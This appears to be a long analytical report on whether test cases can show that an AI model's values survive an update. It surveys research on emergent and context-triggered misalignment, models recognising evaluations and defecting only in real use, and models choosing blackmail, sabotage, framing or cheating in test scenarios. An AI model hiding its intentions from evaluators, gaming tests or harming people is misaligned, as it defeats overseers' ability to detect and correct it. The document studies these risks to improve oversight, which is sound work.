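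The model does not seem to have been concealing bad intentions. Under 2% of replies in Kaplan's experiment consisted of misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer, compared with 40% to 80% of the misaligned responses in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment. Reasoning of at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words) hid about four-fifths of the shift at 75%. Even a row of meaningless dots seemed to hide some of it, though this result is less certain. Kaplan suggests that the fine-tuning, which contained no reasoning, may mainly have changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the model's original safety training.

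A defender of the ordinary test can reply that if an assistant always reasons before it answers users, its reasoned verdict is the one that guides its conduct. That is true only while the setting stays the same. If the company later shortens the reasoning to cut costs, that is an update too, and it could let a shift introduced by an earlier update affect the assistant's answers. Reasoning also protects against the shift only up to a point. Qwen's reasoned answers barely changed up to 75% but fell by 9 points at 90%. Kaplan trained each copy separately, so this doesn't show what happens over a series of updates. But it suggests that several updates could each pass with reasoning on while moving the model closer to the point where the shift affects its reasoned answers.

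The company should therefore run its anchors with reasoning on and off, and compare the old and new versions within each setting. It should decide beforehand what to do when a model runs out of space before it answers. Kaplan at first discarded such attempts and asked again. A later run that instead cut the reasoning short and made the model answer showed a fall of 4.4 points at 75%, so discarding attempts had probably hidden part of the shift.

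This is one study of two models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, in chat format, and the researcher introduced the harmful training on purpose. Most doses were tested with a single training run, and measurements from different servers varied by up to 3 points. That variation is far too small to explain a 30-point gap, but nobody knows whether reasoning hides shifts as completely in larger models or after ordinary updates.

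### Order, wording and conduct

An anchor usually presents every relevant fact in one message, but users often give the facts in pieces and mention what they would like to do. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) measured how much such differences affect models' advice. They simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asked one of four leading models for advice about one of 200 dilemmas. Each dilemma came with one consideration for an action and one against it. The researchers varied the order of the considerations, whether they came in one message or two, whether the user stated a view, and what the user added later. One of the four models scored all the advice on a scale from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it").

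Reversing the order of the considerations changed 13% to 22% of judgments, depending on the model, and splitting them across two messages changed 10% to 24%. Order had a significant effect only when the considerations came in separate messages, in which case the models gave more weight to the later one. When the user stated a view, three of the models moved towards it by an average of 2% to 6.5% of the scale, and their justifications often shifted too. Claude Opus 4.6 did not shift significantly. But all four models ignored a remark about the weather, and they generally changed their advice when the user added a relevant fact.

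Tennant and colleagues chose dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, so the effects on anchors would probably be smaller. Unsteady verdicts also don't refute a claim of preservation, since order may sway the versions before and after an update equally. But an update can change how strongly an assistant responds to order or to the user's wishes. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 had become too sycophantic, and an anchor in which the user expresses no wish is a poor test for that.

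The company could present each anchor to both versions in twelve forms, combining two orders, one or two messages, and three options for the user's view (none, for or against). That would take 12,000 conversations per version but still cover only 1,000 cases. It would also imitate real use only to a limited extent, because Tennant and colleagues' conversations followed a fixed template and had at most five turns.

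A question in a different form still tests only what the assistant writes in reply. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a model's answers about short hypothetical cases are unlikely to represent the conduct of an agent built on that model. An agent consists of a model and a *scaffold*, software that feeds the model information and carries out its commands. Anyone who infers an agent's conduct from a questionnaire assumes that the model will behave inside a scaffold as its answers suggest, and that this behaviour will carry over from one real situation to another.

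Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on the scaffold. In their example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its developers will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then has to answer whether it will. A real agent in that position might see messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about the new version and a list of files. Nobody would point out the decision to the agent or offer it two options. It could also do far more than answer yes or no, and each action would change what it sees next.

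An anchor has the same weakness. It might state that a mother is confused and has not agreed to sell her house, whereas an assistant helping her son with the sale would have to work that out from a doctor's letter and an unsigned form in his email. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that how far answers carry over to conduct is an open empirical question. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, good answers in chat did not carry over to conduct.

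Even measuring how well a model's stated values match its choices is difficult. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values in the abstract and to choose between actions in dilemmas where those values conflict, then compared the two rankings. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the correlation between its rankings was about 0.2. When it could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because its weak preferences no longer counted. When the models could also give those answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

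A developer could therefore report a strong link between values and choices, or none, depending on which answers it allowed. Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of values into its instructions. This did not reliably make the model's choices match the ranking, and it often made the match worse. The choices were themselves answers to written dilemmas, so even a correlation of 0.7 would not establish how a model behaves when it can move money.

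A more direct test would be to give the old and new assistants the same work with simulated tools. For example, the company could have both prepare 500 tax returns, some with a note about cash rent in the file, and compare the completed forms.

### Suspicion of being tested

Even a test of conduct assumes that the assistant behaves in the test as it would with a real user. Kovařík and colleagues show how much depends on this. They imagine a company that tests a coding assistant 1,000 times before it releases it. The company thinks there is an even chance that the assistant is misaligned. A misaligned assistant has a 1% chance of defecting on each input, by deliberately writing insecure code, and an aligned one never defects. If all 1,000 tests are clean, the odds that the assistant is misaligned become

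(50 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) : (50 × 1¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 1 : 23,000

This reassurance depends on the assumption that the 1% is fixed and applies equally in testing and in use. If the misaligned assistant instead recognises every test and defects only in use, it will pass all 1,000 tests, just as an aligned one would, and the odds will stay at 50:50 however many tests the company adds. The software that lowered diesel cars' emissions during official tests shows that this behaviour doesn't require intention or understanding.

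Current models often suspect a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a misaligned assistant suspected 96% of tests, behaved well in those and defected at the usual 1% rate in the rest, it would have a 67% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. Passing them all would then lower the odds that an assistant is misaligned only from 50:50 to about 40:60.

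That calculation assumes the worst about how suspicion affects behaviour, but a model can suspect a test without acting differently. In Kaplan's study, answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests drifted no more than answers to the others. With 100 harmful examples in its prompt, the unmodified Qwen mentioned being tested in 75% of its responses, but its answers did not shift. Kaplan also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

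In OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings in a safety test and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is the opposite of the gap people usually fear. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

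A model's performance seems to have depended more on what it thought the test was for than on whether it suspected a test. Infobae reports that the model succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 22.8% of those in which it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. In a separate experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose shifted its performance substantially in opposite directions. The purpose of a typical anchor is easy to guess, so an assistant's answer may reflect what it thinks the examiner wants.

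If the gap between test and use were the same size for every model, it would cancel out in a comparison of two versions. But the gaps differed by 27 points between models, so two models could score the same in the test and differ by 27 points in use. The test cases were matched to real ones only approximately, and the models were not necessarily successive versions of one product. OpenAI replies in *How we measure alignment* that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. That makes the test useful for comparing models, but it doesn't make it precise enough to support a limit of 1 changed verdict in 1,000.

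An update can also change how a model responds to knowing that it is being tested. In a small experiment that it calls very tentative, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave two successive Claude models a task that tempts them to cheat. Adding a line that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1 and from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2. A developer who compared the two models only with that line included would have seen cheating fall by 46 points between versions, when it fell by 23 points without the line.

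Developers take this problem seriously. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic says in a 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, which would weaken the evidence from their behaviour. Kaplan mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

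More realistic tests should help, because if a system can't tell tests from use at all, a clean result becomes informative again, even about a system that chooses how often to defect. In Kovařík and colleagues' simplest model of that situation, 1,000 tests catch a misaligned assistant about 63% of the time. If it passes, it defects about 10 times in 10,000 uses, compared with 100 times at the fixed rate of 1%. But the assumption that the system can't tell the two apart is hard to meet, and if real use sometimes contains clues that tests lack, more tests may not improve the chance of detection.

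OpenAI makes its tests more realistic by having different models continue the same anonymised real conversations, with another model simulating the responses of any tools. Inconsistencies in the simulated responses can still reveal that the setting is artificial, and a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may not seem so to the next. The company with the tax assistant would therefore have to recheck the realism of its tests after each update. Developers with access to a model's internals can instead adjust its internal activity during a test. Hua and colleagues, whose work Kaplan cites, trained a model to behave differently when it detected a test, then used this method to make it behave in the test as it did with real users.

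The company can also check the measurement premise directly. It could release the new version to a small group of users who agree to have their conversations studied, and draw a random sample of cases in which the assistant helped someone do something. Staff would rewrite each case as a short test question, ask the same version that question, and count how often its verdict conflicts with what it did. They would do the same for the old version, using its logs. If conflicts had risen from 2% to 5%, about 600 cases from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Detecting a smaller rise would take many more cases, and some users would have acted on the new version's advice before the check was finished.

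## How far changes in an AI system's values spread

If changes in values usually spread through the whole model, anchors would reveal most of them, and the extension premise would be well supported. If changes often stay local, anchors can miss them. The theoretical bounds on untested cases can't show which is more common, but researchers have deliberately changed many models and looked for effects elsewhere.

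### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence that changes in values spread widely comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer was code with an unmentioned security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. When asked harmless questions unrelated to programming, it also sometimes praised Nazi ideology, gave illegal advice or said that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% before the training. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

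Training on secure code did not produce broad misalignment, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intention implied by the answers matters more than their content. If so, tax examples that quietly help users cheat could do more damage than examples that openly explain how tax fraud works.

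Training on data other than insecure code can also cause misalignment. Betley and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, and found misaligned answers in up to 40% of cases. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models trained on the same three subjects with 168 prompts about other subjects, and found misalignment rates of 26.8% for the medical model, 34.5% for the financial model and 27.3% for the sports model. Even training without malicious content can have some effect. *Position*, which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, describes models trained on aesthetic or scatological preferences, for which 5.88% and 4.52% of coherent answers, respectively, were misaligned.

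A replay of anchors would probably detect a shift as large as the one financial advice produced. If that shift affected anchors equally, about 345 of 1,000 answers would be misaligned, far more than the 28 or 70 differences expected from ordinary variation. Anchors might be less affected, because they ask for a verdict on a clear case, while most of the prompts used to measure the shift invite free-form answers. But Betley and colleagues also found marked changes on a benchmark of how often a model violates ethical norms in social decisions, so the effect is not confined to open questions.

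### Models that resist the effect

Later work found smaller and less reliable effects. The original researchers had picked the eight questions behind the 20% figure because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two runs of each. They then had the models complete 240 sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned in both runs. Three others did so in one run.

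This is reassuring about safety, but it weakens the case for anchors, because anchors can miss a harmful change that doesn't spread. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training. After 8 of 40 steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired at least 93% of the skill of writing insecure code, and its other answers showed no significant misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training at such a point, which is good advice for someone who wants the useful part of a narrow task. But if the narrow task is itself harmful, a model stopped there would put security holes in programmers' code and could still pass every anchor.

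Stopping training early may also hide the broader effect rather than prevent it. Under adversarial prompts, an early-stopped version of one of the two susceptible models behaved much like the fully trained version. Betley and colleagues had found that, in a different model, misalignment and skill at the task were too closely linked for early stopping to look promising.

Incidental properties of the training data also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that when a few good examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, most of the effect came from a difference in response length. After equalising the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly push the models into misalignment and back. A company therefore can't count on harmful data to produce a broad shift that anchors will detect.

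### Changes that appear only in certain contexts

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give the clearest examples of changes that anchors would miss. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

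They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, which is closer to real training, where bad examples are usually diluted with good ones. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, under 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. Telling the model to format its answers as Python code raised the rate to 25%. With the same instruction but only 20% insecure code in the data, the rate was 22.3%.

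If 0.4% of answers were misaligned, a replay of 1,000 anchors would produce about four. The 28 or more differences from ordinary variation would easily hide them. Repeating each question would help only if the misaligned answers clustered on a few anchors. Yet if 2% of the assistant's conversations with users contained a trigger and 22.3% of its answers in those conversations were misaligned, the overall rate would be about 4.5 in 1,000, more than four times the company's limit.

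Further training on good examples reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Its answers to the standard questions then looked almost perfect, but it still gave misaligned answers about ten times as often under the coding instruction, at 0.41%. The company should therefore include test cases that resemble the new training data. After a tax update, it could rewrite a few hundred anchors so that the same facts appear in a conversation about a tax return.

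Nobody has established why the effects of narrow training spread. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three kinds of explanation: training strengthens a misaligned character that the model can already imitate, the model learns the intention that the data imply, or the effect comes from the training process itself. If a single misaligned character took over in every context, almost any anchors would reveal it. But Dubiński and colleagues think models also learn characters tied to particular contexts.

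Changes in values spread unevenly even without an obvious trigger. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow training helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. If this holds for ordinary updates, a company could choose test cases partly by where it expects the damage.

### Opinions that shift with the training data

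Emergent misalignment usually involves training on deliberately bad examples. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied more ordinary training. They asked small Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during training. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral.

The models acquired much of their outlook during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. When one Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. Training the same model instead on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, made it more supportive of immigration. People generally use both datasets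 to teach a model to follow instructions, not to give it opinions.

Preference training, the next stage, rewards the better of two responses and moved these opinions much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect as minimal, although one method raised support for climate action by 0.27, for immigration by 0.18 and for abortion by 0.11. A developer who checked only abortion would have seen less than half of the largest shift. The preferred and rejected responses in standard datasets mostly differ in style, so training on them does little to change a model's opinions. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs whose responses took opposite sides, one method increased a model's support for immigration by 0.53, while another, which penalises departures from the earlier model, barely changed it.

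Anchors would have detected little or none of this, since they exclude contested political questions by design. The study tested no settled moral cases, so it doesn't show whether verdicts on them changed too. It does suggest that 20 clean preference-training updates are weak support for the extension premise when the next update is supervised fine-tuning.

### More consistent verdicts, no better judgment

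Training aimed directly at moral reasoning can also have uneven effects. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and had a small model, Gemma-4 4B, argue each from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory. The model wrote eight arguments at a time and compared them in pairs, and the training rewarded the ones it picked. The researchers hoped that learning to argue better would also improve the model's judgment.

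| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Advice accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Advice sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Correct moral identified for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model gave firmer and more consistent verdicts, but it accepted users' framing more often and became slightly worse at interpreting fables. A larger model's scores for the same advice also showed more acceptance of the user's framing. The experiment used one small model with a single run per configuration, though consistency improved and judgment worsened under two variants of the training.

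A fixed set of anchors would probably have missed the increased deference to users, because anchors contain no slanted framing for the model to accept. Of 587 dilemmas with a clear answer, the model called five irresolvable before training and three after, so that measure would not have revealed the change either. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues note that checks for consistency would hide the risk, because consistency improved. Anchors based on fables would have worked better, since the model got about three more answers in every 100 wrong after training.

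### A changed priority that leaves small conflicts alone

Ji (2026), in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, built a small model in which the relevant numbers were visible, whereas in the experiments above nobody knew exactly what had changed inside the model. Ji's model chose between two community workshops by counting the people each would help and adding points if the organisers had promised to run it. Training had set these at about 12 points for an ordinary promise and 24 for a formal pledge. Ji lowered them to 2.5 and 4.5 and changed nothing else. Each percentage below counts only cases where the model made the same choice with the options in either order.

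| Conflict between a promised workshop and a larger one | Choice counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary promise, 1–2 more people helped | Keeps the promise | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Ordinary promise, 3–6 more people helped | Breaks the promise | 8.3% | 100% |
| Formal pledge, 1–4 more people helped | Keeps the pledge | 100% | 100% |
| Formal pledge, 5–6 more people helped | Breaks the pledge | 0% | 83.3% |

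In one version, the edited model still kept an ordinary promise to help three people when breaking it would help five others, but broke it when doing so would help six. Its accuracy on factual questions about the workshops did not change. If the company's anchors about promises were all cases where breaking the promise would do little extra good, none would have revealed the edit.

The choice of anchors matters less when an edit is cruder. In an earlier experiment with a simpler model, Ji compared two edits of the same size. The first moved the parameters partway towards those of a version already trained to favour larger groups. It reversed the model's choice in every conflict where four more people would benefit, and in none where the difference was smaller. The second took a single step in the direction that would most quickly improve performance on examples favouring the larger group.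 It reversed the model's choice in almost every conflict and made the model 14.8 percentage points less accurate at identifying the larger group. Anchors about small conflicts would have detected the second edit but not the first.

Ji's models are tiny, and the one with visible points was designed to have an editable priority. Ji uses them to prove that a change can be large, systematic and undetectable with a plausible set of anchors, but not that training a language model often causes such changes. Ji leaves open whether anyone could find a similar mechanism in an ordinary language model.

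### Training on reasons

If a model's verdicts all depended on a few general reasons, a change in one of those reasons would affect many cases, and agreement on anchors would be stronger evidence about the rest. Anthropic has some evidence that training can work this way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to achieve a goal. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

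Another dataset, less similar to the test, consisted of conversations in which users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misconduct as much as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. Training on examples close to the test improved the test score but not the results of audits kept separate from training. A company that trains on its anchors may likewise improve the model's results on those anchors but not on other cases.

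The results are more informative about how to give a model values than about whether an update preserves them. The most relevant finding is that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's principles survived later reinforcement learning. However, that training was meant to make the model less harmful, so it was an easier test than an update with a different aim, such as improving tax advice. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful conduct in situations their evaluations don't cover.

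Reasons taught in training can also create differences that tests on the original subject won't reveal. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by affordability, and the other's by a liking for American things. Both copies then received identical fine-tuning on the preferences themselves. Afterward, the first preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Anchors about cheese would have shown little difference between them. This is a toy example, but it shows that Goodman's problem of competing rules can arise in real training.

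Including explanations in training is therefore a worthwhile precaution for the company. Explanations may make the AI system's judgments more coherent, but the company would still have to test this on subjects far from those in the training examples.

### Reading traits from internal activity

Some methods try to detect a shift without relying on answers to moral questions. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the simplest, the *linear probe*. A researcher has a model process many texts about cats, records the activity of its artificial neurons each time, and averages the results. The average defines a direction along which the researcher can measure later activity. Researchers can do the same for a character trait, such as flattery or dishonesty, and they call the resulting direction a *persona vector*. A developer with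 a set of these vectors could monitor many traits at once and compare the measurements before and after each update.

This could work for emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that narrow training draws on directions already present in the model, so a developer might be able to identify them beforehand. Test prompts may not even be necessary. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Fierro and Roger, who detected the problem during training by comparing the changes to a model's parameters with a known direction for misalignment. The evidence so far is limited to models with about 7 billion parameters.

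These methods also have weaknesses. A developer can only monitor traits that somebody has thought to look for, so a list of directions can be as incomplete as a coverage map. A reading can also be hard to interpret, as Kaplan found with the power-seeking scale. Astral Codex Ten describes a related problem with more elaborate methods, in which a pattern that researchers took to represent God could also respond to vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

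Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, said in December 2026 that such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. They can still serve as an alarm. An unusual reading would give the company a reason to test more cases in that area, or to delay a release, even if every anchor held. A normal reading should not replace any of the tests.

### An experiment on the extension premise

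None of these studies measures how often all the anchors hold while verdicts elsewhere change, which is what the company most needs to know. The company could measure this by making 300 different updates to copies of its assistant. Some should be ordinary, such as training on tax, medicine or a friendlier tone. Others should plant a shift in values, such as excusing lies that save money, at several strengths. Weak shifts are particularly important because strong ones may break so many anchors that they reveal little about what anchors miss. Some planted shifts should be diluted with good data or tied to a context, as in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. The people who design the updates should not see the anchors.

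For each update, the company would replay the 1,000 anchors and compare the old and new versions on 20,000 random questions from real use. If verdicts changed at the margin of 1 in 2,000, about ten would differ, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. Staff would repeat any question whose verdict changed and record serious changes separately. They would also test several hundred cases that resemble each update's training data. Some updates should be shams that change nothing, as in Kaplan's null test. In total, the random questions would require six million comparisons, as many as the conversations the company handles in six days.

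| | Changes elsewhere within the margin | Changes elsewhere above the margin |
|---|---|---|
| All anchors hold | Correct pass | Miss |
| Some anchor verdict changes | False alarm | Correct warning |

Suppose all anchors hold in 120 of the 300 updates, and 18 of those 120 exceed the margin elsewhere. The extension premise would then have failed in 15% of the updates where the anchors held (95% confidence interval roughly 10% to 22%). If none of the 120 exceeded the margin, the zero-failure bound would put the failure rate for updates like these below 2.5%.

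The 15% would depend on how many harmful updates the designers had included, so the company couldn't apply it directly to its next release. For each type of update, it should instead calculate how often harmful updates pass and how often acceptable ones do. If 20% of harmful updates and 95% of acceptable ones kept every anchor, a clean replay would cut the odds that an update is harmful to about a fifth of their previous value. The company would still need evidence about the previous odds, for instance from its record of past releases.

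Staff could use the same 300 models to compare different tests. They could replace half of the anchors with close calls, or add readings of internal traits, and see which combination misses the fewest harmful updates. They could work out the procedure on small models, which are cheap to train. But in Schreiber and Goldstein's study, consistent spread appeared only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, so the final measurements would have to come from models as large as the one the company sells.

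## Where comparable arguments failed in other fields

Engineers, drug makers and regulators have often reasoned from the cases they tested to cases they hadn't. Some of these arguments failed badly enough for investigators to look for the faulty step, and the company can use those failures to see how its own premises might be false. The failures don't show how often such arguments fail, because hardly anyone investigates a revised chip or a reformulated drug that causes no trouble.

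### Missing entries in the Pentium's division table

In 1993, Intel released the Pentium, a processor with a new, faster method of division. It worked out a quotient digit by digit, as people do in long division, but looked up each digit in a built-in table. *Intel's $475 million error*, which reconstructs the table from the chip's circuits under a microscope, counts 2,048 entries. At each step, the divisor and the current remainder determined which entry the chip used, and that entry held a digit from −2 to 2. Negative digits let the chip correct an earlier digit that was slightly too large. Intel put 0 in the entries for combinations that no division can produce. But five entries that some divisions did reach also held 0 instead of 2, an error too large for later digits to correct.

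Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, explains how careful testing can miss such a fault. Testers often try to exercise every part of a design that can affect the result. If they believe that no division can reach a certain entry, they won't write a test for it, and their tests will look complete. The map premise fails in this way when the people listing the cases omit something that matters because they are sure it is irrelevant.

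Accounts differ on how the entries went missing. Intel said a script had dropped them while copying the table onto the chip. *Intel's $475 million error* found that 16 entries were missing, 11 of them harmlessly, in a pattern that suggests a mathematical mistake about where one region of the table should end. Robert Colwell, who designed a later Intel processor, said engineers shrank the table shortly before release and testers trusted a faulty proof that this was safe. *Intel's $475 million error* rejects his account because the previous chip, from which the table supposedly came, had no such table. In all three accounts, the Pentium went on sale before anyone had properly checked the finished table.

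Pratt puts the fault's rate for random numbers at one error in nine billion divisions, or one every 75 minutes on a chip that does nothing but divide. *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) shows why the rate was so low even though five of the 2,048 entries were wrong. A division could reach a bad entry only from the entry directly below it, and only if the divisor, written in binary, had six ones in a row at a particular place.

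But people don't divide random numbers. Pratt picked pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 100, subtracted one millionth from each, and divided one by the other. About one in 400 of these divisions was wrong by at least one part in a million. For example, 4.999999 ÷ 14.999999 came out as 0.333329 instead of 0.33333329. Errors were over 20 million times as common in these divisions as in random ones.

Intel estimated that a typical user would meet an error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold a competing processor, estimated that it could happen every few days. The estimates differ so much because they assume different mixes of divisions, and Edelman doubts that anyone can evaluate the risk to users. *Intel's $475 million error* mostly supports Intel's estimate, since only one person seems to have noticed the fault in actual use, and IBM's figure seems to rest on numbers chosen to trigger the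 fault. The map premise clearly failed here, but the failure probably did little harm. The harm to an assistant's users would be greater if the overlooked cases were about taking money from relatives.

Intel's testers found the fault in May 1994, and the company considered it trivial. That October, the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed wrong results in a study of prime numbers. Three Pentiums gave the same wrong answer to one division, while his older computers gave the right one. Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. After weeks of bad publicity, it replaced every faulty chip on request, which cost $475 million.

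Nicely's check compared a new version with an old one, and Intel could have done the same on a large scale before release. A 95% chance of hitting the fault takes about 27 billion random divisions, which a Pentium could run in less than four hours, though the slower chip it replaced would take longer. Intel would not have needed to know which table entries mattered, and comparing old and new assistants on random conversations has the same advantage. Edelman also recommends a test program by William Kahan that picks divisions close to the boundaries between regions of the table, where mistakes are most likely. For an assistant, the nearest counterpart to these divisions is close moral calls.

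Intel fixed the lookup table by filling all the unused entries with 2, so correct division no longer depended on anyone being right about which entries it could reach. Similarly, a rule that a person must approve every large transfer works no matter where the assistant's judgment has changed.

### Ariane 5 and Volkswagen

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute into its flight. The official inquiry, led by Jacques-Louis Lions, found that engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after ignition, a number related to that speed became too large for the space the program reserved for it, and the guidance unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a moment earlier.

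The sampling premise was false in this case because Ariane 4's flights, though good evidence about more flights of the same kind, no longer represented the conditions of use. The engineers had not included Ariane 5's flight path in the unit's specification or tested the unit on a simulation of it. When investigators ran that simulation after the accident, it reproduced the failure. The company would make the same mistake if it tested only on last year's conversations. It knows roughly who the tax features will attract, so it can write or collect those users' questions in advance.

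Volkswagen's diesel cars are an example of a false measurement premise. Regulators measured exhaust gases in a laboratory, with the car on rollers, and concluded that it would be as clean on the road. Volkswagen had installed software that detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully switched on the emission controls only then. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that US rules allowed. Repeating the laboratory test would have kept producing passing results. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the deception by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit, and the company admitted the scheme to US regulators in September 2015.

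Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, which few AI developers would do, so the case is weak evidence that an assistant's test results are misleading. It is much better evidence about how to check those results, because the researchers succeeded by measuring emissions where people actually drove. Good judgment is harder to measure than nitrogen oxides, however, so the assistant's developer would need people to read a sample of what the assistant did for its users.

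### Eprex and its new stabiliser

Eprex is a manufactured form of erythropoietin, a hormone that makes the bone marrow produce red blood cells. Many patients with kidney failure need it because their bodies produce too little. For years, the version Johnson & Johnson sold outside the United States contained albumin, a protein from human blood, to keep the hormone stable. European regulators worried that human blood products might transmit the human form of mad cow disease, so in 1998 the company replaced the albumin with a synthetic substance, polysorbate 80, and left the hormone unchanged.

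Manufacturers normally support a change like this by comparing the old and new versions in the laboratory. They check the protein's structure, purity, strength and stability in storage, and may measure its level in the blood of a small group of people. These comparisons can give good reason to think the drug will still treat anaemia, but they can't rule out a rare immune reaction that takes months to develop. No trial large enough to rule one out preceded the switch.

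After 1998, doctors began to see more patients with *pure red cell aplasia*. Their antibodies against the drug also attacked the hormone their own bodies made, so their bone marrow almost stopped producing red cells, and many came to depend on transfusions. Nicole Casadevall and colleagues in Paris described 13 cases in 2002. Bennett and colleagues, in *Pure Red-Cell Aplasia and Epoetin Therapy* (2004), counted 175 reported cases with Eprex between January 1998 and April 2004. For 2001 to 2003, they estimated 18 cases per 100,000 patient-years with the new version, compared with 6 for the version with albumin and 1 for a rival product.

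A trial would need about 16,600 patient-years for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case at a rate of 18 per 100,000 patient-years. This is why the problem came to light through close attention to patients after the change rather than through any comparison before it. The company faces the same difficulty in detecting changed verdicts that are serious but very rare.

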